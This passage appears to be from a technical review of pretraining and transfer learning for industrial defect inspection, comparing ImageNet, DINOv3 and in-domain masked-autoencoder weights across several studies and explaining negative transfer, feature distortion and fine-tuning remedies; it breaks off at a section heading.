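Starting from the usual ImageNet weights instead of random ones raised the score by 0.022. That is a small gain, because the score is averaged over 28 classes and a network that goes from missing one class entirely to marking it perfectly gains 0.036. Some classes have very few examples, such as the "ring" defect, which appears in two training images and one test image. An earlier model with a ResNet-34 backbone and ImageNet weights scored 0.506, and its lead over the randomly initialised network was not statistically significant.

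Torpey and colleagues also tried two semi-supervised methods, which learn from labelled and unlabelled cells together. CCT had the highest mIoU of all, 0.550, but was not significantly better than the COCO start or the ImageNet SimCLR start. U2PL scored 0.448, significantly worse than random weights. It learns partly from its own uncertain guesses about the unlabelled images, and wrong guesses can make its training worse. They ran each method only once because of the cost.

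The choice of starting weights made a difference only for cracks, where the COCO and ImageNet SimCLR weights clearly beat all the others (p ≤ 0.0001). COCO's advantage makes sense because that network had already learned to label pixels, and its pretrained decoder, which turns features into a pixel map, was transferred too. The average defect in these images covers 1.5% of the picture, compared with 24% for a normal feature, so exact position matters.

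Training length and network type may explain why ImageNet pretraining mattered so much on steel and so little on solar cells. The solar-cell network trained for 1,000 passes through the data and the steel network for 50, and He and colleagues had found that a longer schedule can erase the benefit of pretraining. The steel network was also a transformer, the type that gained most from pretraining on medical images. Neither study varied both training length and network type, so how much each contributed is unknown.

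### Pretraining on the inspection images themselves

In-domain pretraining on images other than wafer maps has mostly meant the masked autoencoder, which hides most of an image and learns to rebuild it. Röhrich and colleagues used one on acoustic images of solder joints. It works as follows:

1. Cut the 64 by 64 pixel image into 64 patches of 8 by 8 pixels.
2. Turn each patch into a list of numbers and add a code for its position.
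3. Choose 48 of the 64 patches at random and remove them.
4. Pass the 16 remaining patches through the encoder, a vision transformer. This becomes the backbone later.
5. Put the same learned placeholder into each of the 48 gaps and let a small decoder predict the pixels of the whole image.
6. Measure the error on the hidden patches only, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the true pixels of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the prediction, the error is

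$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2 .$$

The hidden patches change on every pass, so even a small set of images provides many different training examples. To fill in a missing stretch of a crack, the encoder has to learn what cracks and solder pads look like. After 1,000 passes, the engineer discards the decoder, attaches a head to the encoder and fine-tunes both on the labelled images.

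The dataset covers 1,800 LEDs over 1,500 cycles between −40 °C and 125 °C, with each solder joint imaged at five points, for 9,000 images in total. The network predicts how much the joint's heat-flow measurement has worsened, and the score is the mean squared error, so lower is better. The ImageNet column shows results for transformers pretrained on ImageNet as masked autoencoders, rather than with class labels as is usual.

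| Network | From scratch | ImageNet | Solder joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti, 5.7 million weights | 0.0380 | 0.0345 | 0.0310 |
| ViT-S, 22.1 million | 0.0368 | 0.0339 | 0.0335 |
| ViT-B, 86.7 million | 0.0380 | 0.0335 | 0.0304 |

ImageNet weights reduced ViT-B's error by 12%, and pretraining on solder joints reduced it by 20%. But VGG-11, an older convolutional network, reached an error of 0.0320 with ordinary supervised training, lower than every transformer that started from ImageNet weights. Much of the benefit of pretraining here came from compensating for the transformer's need for large amounts of data.

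The best transformer beat VGG-11 by 0.0016, and each figure appears to come from a single run. The in-domain ViT-S did worse than the much smaller ViT-Ti by 0.0025, with no obvious reason. The ranking of VGG-11 and the in-domain transformers could therefore easily change in another run. The gap between ImageNet and in-domain pretraining is larger for ViT-Ti and ViT-B but nearly zero for ViT-S.

None of these errors is small in practice. If the labels are fractions, as their definition suggests, a squared error of 0.0304 corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points, while an LED counts as defective when it worsens by 20%. Röhrich and colleagues don't report how many defective joints each network would pass.

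In a few example images, Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions that most influence a prediction, showed that the ViT-B with ImageNet weights relied on the bright gaps between the solder pads, even when cracks were plainly visible. These gaps differ between the nine LED types, and some types fail more readily than others, so a network can guess fairly well by recognising the type. That approach would let through a cracked joint on a normally robust LED and would be useless for a new type. The network pretrained on solder joints relied on the cracks when there were any, and otherwise on voids and the gaps between pads. The examples don't show how often either network behaved this way.

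The data split is a weak point. The paper reports 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, but not whether the five images of each LED stay together. If the team split by image, about 97% of the test images would have at least one other image of the same joint in the training set ($1 - 0.4^4$). A network could then learn to recognise individual joints and estimate their wear from their earlier or later condition. The paper also doesn't say whether the pretraining left out the test images. Splitting by image or pretraining on test images would favour the in-domain networks if they recognise individual joints better than the others do.

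In *AOI-SSL*, Figueira, van Gastel and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain on wire bonds, which connect a chip to its package. Their networks mark the pixels of the wires, the ball and wedge bonds, and the epoxy, and later inspection steps need these outlines to find faults. Each image has two grey channels, taken under different lights. The team trained a masked autoencoder for 3,000 passes over more than 7,000 unlabelled images of over 50 devices, then fine-tuned it on part of a set of 625 labelled images, with a limit of eight hours on one graphics card.

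The best network, FasterViT-0, a transformer with some convolutional layers, reached an mIoU of 60.3. The best convolutional network with ImageNet weights, a ResNet-18, reached 52.4. The two networks differ in backbone and decoder as well as pretraining. Changing only the decoder lowered the ResNet-18's score by 8.9 points, to 43.5, more than the 7.9-point gap between the two networks.

A fairer comparison is available, although the paper gives it only as percentages. Pretraining on wire-bond images raised FasterViT-0's mIoU by 40.9% and that of a small plain transformer, ViT-Tiny, by 50.7%. Working backwards from the final scores gives the from-scratch figures:

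| Network | From scratch | ImageNet | Wire bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FasterViT-0 | about 42.8 | – | 60.3 |
| ViT-Tiny | about 35.5 | – | 53.5 |
| ResNet-18 with U-Net++ decoder | – | 52.4 | – |

In-domain pretraining therefore gained about 17.5 and 18 points. These gains are for eight hours of training, and networks trained from scratch might catch up with longer training. The fine-tuning recipe may also have lowered their scores. It trains the early layers in smaller steps to protect what they have learned, and in the team's tests, removing the smaller steps cut the score from 53.7 to 33.7. If the from-scratch networks used the same recipe, their early layers would have learned slowly from random weights. The table doesn't show whether ImageNet weights would have done as well in FasterViT-0, because it lists no network with both kinds of pretraining.

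### Where in-domain pretraining added little

On steel, the same idea gained nothing after fine-tuning. Hemmingsson and Olsson pretrained a randomly initialized ViT-B/16 on steel images with either a masked autoencoder or DINO, which trains a network to match the output of a slowly averaged copy of itself on different crops of the same image. After fine-tuning, macro-F1 was 0.695 with the masked autoencoder and 0.688 with DINO, against 0.695 for training from scratch. With a frozen backbone, the scores were 0.684 and 0.800, against 0.551 for random weights. The pretraining had produced useful features, and fine-tuning either overwrote them or learned as much without them.

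Short pretraining is a likely reason for the poor result. On steel, the masked autoencoder ran for 50 passes and DINO for 15, compared with 1,000 passes on solder joints and 3,000 on wire bonds. Hemmingsson and Olsson also tried 75 passes for the masked autoencoder and found no consistent improvement, but that is still far fewer than in the other two cases.

The pretraining method also matters. Figueira and colleagues compared three kinds of in-domain pretraining for the ViT-Tiny on wire bonds. The masked autoencoder reached an mIoU of 53.5, compared with 40.0 for DINO, 41.6 for iBOT, which combines DINO with hidden patches, and 35.5 for training from scratch. Figueira and colleagues suspect that rebuilding pixels teaches fine geometry, while DINO learns to group images by overall content, which varies little among images of wire bonds.

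Torpey and colleagues give a related explanation for their solar cells. SimCLR trains a network to produce similar features for two random crops of the same image. Both crops of a dog photograph usually show some of the dog, but one crop of a solar cell may contain a crack while the other contains none, and the network learns to treat them as the same. To check this explanation, they repeated the experiment on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many objects in each picture. Pretraining on Cityscapes gave an mIoU of 0.189, compared with 0.243 for pretraining on ImageNet.

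The solar-cell experiment also trained SimCLR with batches of only 32 images. SimCLR needs large batches because it learns by telling each image apart from the others in its batch, so the 0.517 for in-domain pretraining may be lower than the method could reach. Torpey and colleagues conclude that the size of the pretraining set matters more than its similarity to the target, but their in-domain pretraining was too weak to settle this. A masked autoencoder would have been a more informative test, because it doesn't depend on batch size in this way and never has to treat two crops as equivalent.

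### ImageNet first, then the inspection images

A factory can combine the two by starting the in-domain pretraining from ImageNet weights, as Hemmingsson and Olsson did with both methods.

| Start | Macro-F1, fine-tuned | False rejects | Escapes | Macro-F1, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.924 | 35 | 14 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet, then masked autoencoder on steel | 0.962 | 27 | 5 | 0.907 |
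| ImageNet, then DINO on steel | 0.933 | 48 | 1 | 0.770 |

(The false rejects and escapes are for the fine-tuned networks.)

The extra step raised the scores of the fine-tuned networks and lowered those of the frozen ones. After DINO, the frozen backbone rejected 269 good images, against 32 with plain ImageNet weights. The simplest option, a new head on untouched ImageNet features, had the best macro-F1 in the comparison. But the fine-tuned networks with the extra step missed fewer defects than the ones without it (5 and 1, against 14), and in a steel mill a missed defect may well be worse than a few false rejects. The frozen ImageNet backbone missed 6 defects, so the best options differ by only a handful of images.

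*Damage detection using in-domain and cross-domain transfer learning* (Bukhsh, Jansen and Saeed, 2021) compared random weights, ImageNet weights and weights trained on other inspection images for detecting damage in concrete. It tested three standard convolutional networks and some small ones on six public sets of between 1,027 and 60,010 photographs, most of them of cracks in bridges. Weights from other inspection images did better than random weights, and combining inspection images with ImageNet did better than using either source alone, especially on the smallest sets.

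Bukhsh and colleagues also found that ImageNet weights helped only when they fine-tuned the backbone. With frozen backbones, the large pretrained networks did about as well as small, simple ones. On steel, by contrast, the frozen backbone was best. The steel network was a transformer that fine-tuning may have disturbed, while the concrete networks were convolutional, so a factory would have to test both freezing and fine-tuning on its own images.

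### ImageNet against DINOv3

Pretrained weights for photographs no longer come only from ImageNet. Meta trained the DINOv3 family of networks without labels on about 1.7 billion web images. Its smaller members, including a version of the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T, were trained to imitate a much larger one. Gharbage and colleagues, some of them at the tyre maker Michelin, compared this version with a ConvNeXt-T trained on ImageNet's labels and with a ResNet-50, the conventional choice. The tasks were marking defective pixels on steel strip and rubber rings, scored by mIoU, and drawing boxes around defects in casting X-rays, scored by mAP@50.

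| Weights | Backbone | Steel strip | Rubber rings | Casting X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | fine-tuned | 63.28 | 73.87 | 24.42 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | frozen | 62.04 | 73.25 | 21.32 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | fine-tuned | 62.97 | 73.26 | 29.74 |
| DINOv3, ConvNeXt-T | frozen | 62.40 | 72.32 | 7.88 |
| DINOv3, ConvNeXt-T | fine-tuned | 64.01 | 75.60 | 27.84 |

On the steel and rubber photographs, the two frozen ConvNeXt backbones were within a point of each other. After fine-tuning, DINOv3 was ahead by 1.0 and 2.3 points. The paper's text reports gains of more than ten points for this comparison, but its table of scores contradicts that. With ImageNet weights, ConvNeXt-T was no better than the older ResNet-50 on either set, but it was 5.3 points ahead on the X-rays and 4.5 points ahead on a fourth set, of aerial photographs.

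On the X-rays, a frozen DINOv3 backbone scored only 7.88, against 21.32 for the ImageNet one. Fine-tuning raised DINOv3's score by 20 points, but it was still 1.9 points behind the fine-tuned ImageNet backbone. Gharbage and colleagues attribute this to differences between X-rays and web images in contrast, texture and the way objects appear. But ImageNet also consists of web photographs, so these differences alone can't explain why its weights did much better. The training settings could be part of the reason, because the team used the standard ConvNeXt settings for both backbones, and those were not chosen for DINOv3's features.

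Gharbage and colleagues ran each configuration with a single random seed and did no tuning for individual datasets. The rubber-ring set has only 158 training images and 39 validation images for nine classes, so a lead of 2.3 points is weak evidence. The 13-point gap between the frozen backbones on X-rays is much less likely to be due to chance. The X-ray split is stricter than most because the validation images come from separate series of X-rays, which may be one reason all the X-ray scores are low.

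The study includes no networks trained from scratch, so its results can be used to rank the two kinds of weights but not to measure the transfer gain from either. The frozen results do show that the ImageNet features were of some use on these photographs. Fine-tuning the whole ConvNeXt-T added less than a point over freezing the backbone on steel strip, and nothing on rubber rings. In both cases, though, the backbone feeds a large trained decoder, which can make up for much of what the frozen features lack.

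### Frozen features when there are no defects to learn from

A factory with almost no labelled defects can't fine-tune a network in the usual way. Anomaly detectors avoid this problem by learning only what good parts look like, and most of them use frozen features from a network pretrained on photographs. PatchCore, which stores features from good parts, did well on the factory images of Baitieva and colleagues without any training of the backbone. This is probably the strongest practical case for weights pretrained on photographs, since a factory can use them before it has seen a defect.

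Electron microscope images of chips are harder for such a store, because the circuit layout varies between products and a pattern that is normal in one may look abnormal compared with another. *Unsupervised Integrated-Circuit Defect Segmentation via Image-Intrinsic Normality* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) takes the reference from the test image itself, since even a defective chip image is mostly normal and repetitive. The method condenses features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, into six summaries of what is normal in the image. A decoder then rebuilds the features of every region from these summaries alone. It can rebuild normal regions but not defects, so a large error marks a defect. During training, the researchers paste artificial defects into images so that the model learns to leave them out of the summaries.

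They tested it on 2,990 images from three stages of chip production. The scores are AUROC for whole images, in per cent.

| Method | Wiring layers | Deposition | Removal of temporary gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (DINOv2 features) | 97.6 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
| AA-CLIP | 95.7 | 97.9 | 73.1 |
| MuSc | 92.2 | 98.0 | 82.8 |
| MAE-IC, a masked autoencoder for chip images | 81.7 | 97.6 | 82.6 |
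| WinCLIP | 65.1 | 90.9 | 64.7 |

Features learned from photographs can support defect detection on electron microscope images. They did better here than a masked autoencoder designed for chips, but the methods differ in everything else too, and nobody isolated the effect of the features by running Zhao and colleagues' method with ImageNet features or features learned from chip images. The gap between WinCLIP and the best method shows how much the results depend on what is built on top of the features. The amount of reference data also matters. With a single training image, the new method scored 82.2 on the removal of temporary gates, 15 points below its result with the full training set.

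Figueira and colleagues tested frozen features more directly. They cut the labelled wire-bond images into patches and stored each patch's features with its labels. To segment a new image, the system finds the most similar stored patches and copies their labels, weighted by similarity, so the backbone needs no fine-tuning. The mIoU was 47.8 with features from DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million photographs, and 48.1 with features from the team's own masked autoencoder, which was trained on about 7,000 wire-bond images. The scores are nearly equal, but the masked autoencoder had less than half as many weights and ran about three times as fast.

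This lookup was especially good on wedge bonds, which make up less than 1% of the labelled pixels. It reached an IoU of 44.4 with in-domain features and 45.8 with DINOv2, compared with 9.2 for the fine-tuned ResNet-18. Part of that lead probably comes from the thresholds, which were tuned per class for the lookup but left at 0.5 for the fine-tuned networks. A network trained on few examples of a class seldom gives it a probability above 0.5. The lookup failed on images with unusually low contrast, where similarity to the stored patches dropped and some masks came out empty.

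*A Mixture of Experts Foundation Model for Scanning Electron Microscopy Image Analysis* (Ahmed, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a masked autoencoder pretrained on 125,000 unlabelled electron microscope images of metals, ceramics, polymers and other materials, taken on several instruments. The paper reports that the model sharpens out-of-focus images better than earlier methods, which matters for measuring line widths on chips. One baseline was a masked autoencoder pretrained on ImageNet, included to isolate the effect of the pretraining images. But the new model also passes each image patch through one of eight specialised sub-networks and had extra training on fine detail, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all these differences. The sharpening results are also little evidence of how well the model would find defects.

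### The comparisons side by side

The table shows fine-tuned networks of the same design in each row. The from-scratch figure for wire bonds is the one worked out above.

| Images and score | Study | Labelled images | From scratch | ImageNet | In-domain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot steel, macro-F1 | Hemmingsson and Olsson | 28,932 | 0.695 | 0.924 | 0.695 | ImageNet far ahead, but the from-scratch network probably trained poorly |
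| Solder joints, squared error (lower is better) | Röhrich and colleagues | 9,000 | 0.0380 | 0.0335 | 0.0304 | In-domain ahead, if the split kept each LED's images together |
| Solar cells, mIoU | Torpey and colleagues | 642 | 0.486 | 0.508 | 0.517 | Close to a tie; other photograph weights reached 0.544 |
| Wire bonds, mIoU | Figueira and colleagues | 625 | 42.8 | – | 60.3 | Large in-domain gain within eight hours of training |
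| Steel strip, mIoU | Gharbage and colleagues | 6,666 | – | 62.97 | – | DINOv3 1.0 higher, one run |
| Rubber rings, mIoU | Gharbage and colleagues | 197 | – | 73.26 | – | DINOv3 2.3 higher, one run |
| Casting X-rays, mAP@50 | Gharbage and colleagues | 1,062 | – | 29.74 | – | DINOv3 1.9 lower, one run |

In the three rows with both figures, ImageNet weights did better than random ones, so none of these studies found negative transfer after fine-tuning. All three used large backbones, with 23 to 87 million weights, which are easy to outperform when they are trained from scratch on limited data. Only Röhrich and colleagues also trained a small network designed for the same kind of image. With 4.2 million weights and no pretraining, it had an error of 0.0336, practically the same as the 0.0335 of a ViT-B that had ImageNet weights and was 20 times its size.

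## Negative transfer and the limits of fine-tuning

In the industrial studies that included a from-scratch control, fine-tuning from ImageNet weights never did worse than training from random weights. But a fine-tuned network can still score well on images like those it was trained on and badly on slightly different ones, and the effects of a poor pretrained model can persist even after the network fits every inspection image in the training set.

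### What counts as negative transfer

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define negative transfer by comparing a training method with itself. Let $S$ be the source data (for a pretrained backbone, ImageNet), $T$ the target data (the inspection images), $A$ the training method and $R$ the expected error on new target images. Negative transfer occurs when

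$$R\big(A(S,T)\big) > R\big(A(\varnothing,T)\big),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the method gets no source data. The left side minus the right side is the negative transfer gap. It is positive when transfer hurts, so it has the opposite sign from the transfer gain $G$.

They considered two other baselines and rejected both. Comparing the best method with source data to the best method without it could never show harm, because the best method can always ignore the source data. Comparing a particular method to the best possible method without source data would count a weak network that never used ImageNet as negative transfer merely because a better network exists. Nobody can calculate the best possible error anyway. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem more loosely, as source data or knowledge that undesirably reduces performance on the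 target, and reviews about fifty methods for overcoming it.

Wang and colleagues then varied the source data and the number of target labels. The target images were SLR photographs of 31 kinds of object, and the source images were pictures of the same kinds of object from amazon.com. The method, DANN, trains on both sets at once and pushes the network towards features that don't reveal which set a picture came from. To make the source less useful, they distorted a random share $\varepsilon$ of its images and gave random labels to an independently drawn share of the same size. The table shows the transfer gain in percentage points of accuracy.

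| Target training images with labels | $\varepsilon = 0$ | $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | $\varepsilon = 0.7$ | $\varepsilon = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +73.7 | +37.3 | +17.2 | +9.7 |
| 10% | +28.4 | +4.4 | −1.2 | −18.4 |
| 30% | +1.5 | −6.5 | −8.9 | −28.4 |
| 50% | −4.6 | −12.1 | −18.8 | −23.2 |

Even a badly corrupted source helped when there were no target labels, because the alternative was close to guessing, but when half the target labels were available, even the clean source hurt. The same source data can therefore help one factory and harm another that has labelled more images.

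The harm depended strongly on the wrong labels. When the researchers distorted every source image for a closely matched pair of cameras but kept the labels correct, transfer still helped by at least 6 points with 30% of the target labels. This is mildly reassuring for inspection, where the pretraining images look unlike the inspection images but have correct labels.

The losses in the table probably overstate the risk of ordinary fine-tuning. DANN trains on the source images throughout training, whereas fine-tuning uses them only to set the starting weights. Every network in the table, including the baseline, also began from ImageNet weights, so the figures measure the effect of adding the Amazon pictures but not the effect of ImageNet pretraining.

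To reduce negative transfer, Wang and colleagues weighted each source image by how closely it and its label resembled the target data. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$ with 30% of the labels, this raised accuracy from 51.3% to 80.6%, about what the network reached without any source data. A factory that downloads a pretrained network can't do this without repeating the pretraining.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

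Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when the images change. For a two-class classifier $h$ from a class of classifiers $\mathcal H$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda .$$

- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ are the classifier's error rates on the target and the source.
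- $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is the divergence between the two sets of images, $D_S$ and $D_T$. Take two classifiers from $\mathcal H$ and measure how often they disagree on source images and on target images. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair can produce, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $\lambda$ is the combined error, source plus target, of the best single classifier for both domains. If no classifier does well on both, $\lambda$ is large, and a low source error is no reason to expect a low target error.

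The proof compares $h$ with that best joint classifier, $h^*$. On the source, $h$ and $h^*$ disagree at a rate no higher than the sum of their error rates. Moving to the target raises their disagreement by at most half the divergence. Adding the target error of $h^*$ gives the bound. When the divergence is estimated from a finite sample of images, the bound gains a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

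An engineer can approximate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If its average error is $e$, a closely related divergence is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 for a classifier that can only guess ($e = 0.5$) and 2 for one that is always right ($e = 0$). Any reasonable network can tell wafer maps from ImageNet photographs, so half the divergence is 1, and the bound allows an error of 100% whether or not the backbone is useful.

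Another reason the bound fits fine-tuning only loosely is that it concerns one classifier, trained on the source and used unchanged on the target. Transfer from ImageNet replaces the head with one for different classes, so there is no single classifier whose error on both domains could define $\lambda$. Fine-tuning also trains on target labels. Ben-David and colleagues cover that case with a training error that gives weight $\alpha$ to the target and $1-\alpha$ to the source, which scales the divergence and $\lambda$ in the bound by $1-\alpha$. Fine-tuning on inspection images alone means $\alpha = 1$, so the domain gap drops out of this part of the theory, although experiments show that the starting weights still matter.

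The bound fits the deployment shift much better, because the factory does use one classifier on both the development images and the line images. If the classifier errs on 2% of the development images, half the divergence is 0.20 and $\lambda$ is 0.03, the error on the line can be as high as 25%. The bound covers the worst case, so the error may well stay at 2%. Measuring $\lambda$ requires labels from the line, and a concept shift can raise it while the divergence stays the same.

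### Worse than scratch, equal to scratch, or second best

Engineers may say that transfer "failed" when the pretrained network does worse than the same network trained from scratch, when it does no better, or when it does better but still does worse than some other option. Each of these findings needs different evidence.

Showing that transfer hurt performance requires the comparison in Wang and colleagues' definition, with a long training schedule and a learning rate tuned separately for each initialization. A fine-tuning rate that is too high can lower performance for reasons that have little to do with ImageNet. The comparison also needs repeated runs. With the run-to-run variation in Tolani's wafer-map experiments, a drop of 0.01 in macro-F1 is two standard errors from zero only after about eight runs of each network.

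A claim that pretraining made no difference is harder to support, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. The engineer must choose a margin that matters, such as one point of recall, and show that the whole range of plausible gains lies within it. Few inspection test sets are large enough for this. With 60 defective parts and a recall of 95%, the standard error of the recall is nearly three points. Estimating one network's recall to within a point would take roughly 1,900 defective parts.

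If the pretrained network beats the from-scratch one but does worse than another option, the transfer has succeeded by the formal definition, but the factory should choose the other option. Detecting this requires at least two more networks for comparison, one of the same design with in-domain pretraining and a small one trained from scratch. The solder-joint study included both and found this outcome.

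### How fine-tuning spoils good features

All of these comparisons use test images from the same source as the training images. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning can outperform a frozen backbone on such images but do worse when the images change. They call the cause feature distortion.

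As an invented example, suppose two measurements describe a scratch, its darkness $x_1$ and the roughness of its edges $x_2$, and the true severity is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The backbone computes one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and the head multiplies it by $v$. Pretraining has produced a perfect feature, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the right head is $v = 2$. In the development images, every scratch has smooth edges, so $x_2$ is always 0.

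With a frozen backbone, training moves $v$ to 2, and the model also predicts the severity of rough scratches correctly, although it never trained on one. Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 2. With very small steps, they end at about $v = 1.25$ and $b_1 = 1.60$. The development images contain no information about $b_2$, so it stays at 1. Both models fit the development images perfectly. For a scratch with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, whose severity is 2, the fine-tuned model predicts 1.25.

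Such damage can happen even with tiny steps, as in the example. Kumar and colleagues proved this for two-layer linear networks, where distortion appears even with an infinitesimally small learning rate. A common explanation, that a random head's large early errors send large corrections back into the backbone, is therefore incomplete. The backbone changes to remove an error that the head could have removed alone, and it changes only in the directions that the training images cover.

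Their experiments used six training sets and ten shifted test sets, mostly of everyday objects, with ResNet-50 and a vision transformer as backbones. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows results for their proposed remedy, which trains the head first and then the whole network.

| Test images | Fine-tuned | Frozen backbone | Head first, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
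| Shifted, average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| A near-copy of the familiar set (CIFAR-10.1) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs and other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images, trained on North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

Stopping training earlier didn't help much. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted images to decide when to stop, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy and the frozen backbone 67.1%. They also checked the mechanism directly on photographs of animals, measuring how far each image's features moved during training. Fine-tuning moved them by 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The difference is in the predicted direction but only about 11%, so it supports the theory less strongly than the accuracies do.

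The result holds only when the pretrained features are good for the task and the shift is large. With weaker pretrained weights, fine-tuning could beat the frozen backbone on shifted images too. In inspection, it is often unclear whether the pretrained features are good enough. Frozen ImageNet features did better than fine-tuned ones on hot steel, even on familiar images, but did much worse on casting X-rays. Distortion is therefore a bigger worry for a steel line, where fine-tuning can damage good features, than for an X-ray system, whose features have to change anyway.

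With very few training images, feature distortion can also lower the score on familiar images. According to the theory, the harm occurs in feature-space directions that the training images don't cover, and a few dozen images leave many uncovered, including some that matter for ordinary parts.

### Why turning a poor pretrained model down may not help

Feature distortion damages good pretrained features, but transfer can also fail because the pretrained model was poor to begin with. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (Boharon and Dar, 2026) shows why reducing such a model's influence can fail to fix the problem, using a case simple enough to solve exactly.

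They fit a linear model to $n$ target examples, with inputs $X$ and outputs $y$, and add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights $\hat\theta$. With one pretrained model, in its simplest form,

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{b}\; \lVert y - Xb\rVert^2 + n\alpha\,\lVert b - \hat\theta\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the pretrained weights pull. If there are more examples than weights, the influence of $\hat\theta$ vanishes as $\alpha$ goes to zero. If there are more weights than examples, the solution goes to

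$$\hat\beta \;\to\; X^{+}y + P\hat\theta .$$

Here $X^{+}y$ is the weight vector with the smallest norm that fits the target data exactly, and $P$ keeps the part of $\hat\theta$ that has no effect on any training example. The target data don't determine this part, so it stays as it was in the pretrained model.

Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, with input $(1, 0)$ and output 1. The example fixes the first weight near 1 but gives no information about the second. If the pretrained weights are $(0.3, 5)$, the second weight stays at 5 for every positive $\alpha$. If its true value is 0.2, a model without pretraining that left this weight at 0 would be much closer.

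Ordinary gradient descent starting from $\hat\theta$, with no penalty, reaches the same solution because it never moves the weights in directions that the data don't cover. Training longer therefore doesn't fix the problem in a linear model, but a penalty that pulls all the weights towards zero does. This is ridge regression. The formula reduces to it when $\hat\theta$ is zero, so it also serves as the no-transfer baseline.

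Boharon and Dar give a condition under which transfer from one pretrained model never beats well-tuned ridge regression, provided the pretrained model had more weights than training examples. It is

$$\sigma_\eta^2 + \sigma_\xi^2 > b ,$$

where $\sigma_\eta^2$ measures how far the true weights of the source task lie from those of the target task, $\sigma_\xi^2$ is the noise in the pretraining labels, and $b$ is the overall size of the true target weights. With $m$ pretrained models the right side becomes $b(2m-1)$, so three models can tolerate five times as much mismatch and noise as one. The analysis assumes that the models' errors are independent. Several backbones pretrained on ImageNet share the same images and labels, so combining them would probably help less.

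A ResNet-50 has many more weights than a factory has images, so the training data leave far more of the model undetermined than in the example. But the analysis covers only linear models and simulated data, and a deep network changes its features as it trains. The analysis explains how the effects of a poor initialization can persist through fine-tuning, but not how often this happens in inspection.

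### Protecting the features that are worth keeping

The simplest protection against feature distortion is to train the head before the backbone:

1. Pass the training images through the frozen backbone and store their features.
2. Fit the head to the stored features, using validation images to choose how strongly to penalise large weights.
3. Copy the head into the network, unfreeze the backbone and fine-tune everything, trying several learning rates.

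In the scratch example, step 2 gives $v = 2$. The error is then zero, so step 3 changes nothing. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments with real networks, this order moved the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning, and it matched or beat both alternatives on all ten shifted sets. Fitting the head first adds little time. However, their proof that this order prevents the damage covers only perfect pretrained features. On familiar satellite images, where the frozen features were weak, this order scored 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

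Another protection is to give the early layers smaller steps. For layer $l$ of $L$, a usual rule is

$$\eta_l = \eta_{top}\,\gamma^{\,L-l},$$

where $\eta_{top}$ is the learning rate of the last layer and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With 12 layers and $\gamma = 0.75$, the first layer learns about 24 times more slowly than the last. The large benefit that Figueira and colleagues had from such rates on wire bonds depended on the rest of the recipe, as their mIoU scores show:

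| Learning rate over time | Smaller steps in early layers | Same steps everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Falls gradually (cosine schedule) | 53.7 | 33.7 |
| No cosine schedule | 19.6 | 22.4 |

Without a gradual decay in the learning rate, using smaller learning rates for the early layers lowered the score slightly. An engineer who adds layer-wise rates to an unsuitable schedule could wrongly conclude that they don't work.

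Figueira and colleagues did the reverse for their networks with ImageNet weights, giving the early layers higher learning rates. These layers had learned from three colour channels and now received two grey ones, so they had the most to relearn. The argument is sensible, but the paper reports no comparison run with ordinary rates. The choice depends on whether the early filters still suit the input. The edge filters can still work for X-rays copied into three channels, while one-hot wafer maps or paired grey images may need new ones.

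Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, retrained only a chosen group of layers and froze the rest. Across seven tasks and three types of shift, this matched or beat the usual ways of fine-tuning, and the best group depended on the type of shift. For corrupted images, for example, retraining only the first few layers worked best. They explain that training on a small new dataset can make a network forget useful information from pretraining, and that the layers worth preserving depend on what has changed.

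Lee and colleagues tested surgical fine-tuning with some images from the new conditions to train on, whereas Kumar and colleagues studied feature distortion by testing networks on shifted images without further training. Surgical fine-tuning would suit a factory line whose camera has started to blur and whose engineers have labelled a few hundred of the new images. Retraining the first block might then be enough. If the images look the same but the customer's definition of a defect has changed, the later layers or the head seem a more natural place to start, though the choice has to be made on a validation set. A ResNet has a first layer, four groups of blocks and a head, so trying each in turn takes six runs. With a small validation set, the best of the six will look somewhat better than it is, so its final score should come from images not used to choose it.

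### A trainable network beside the frozen one

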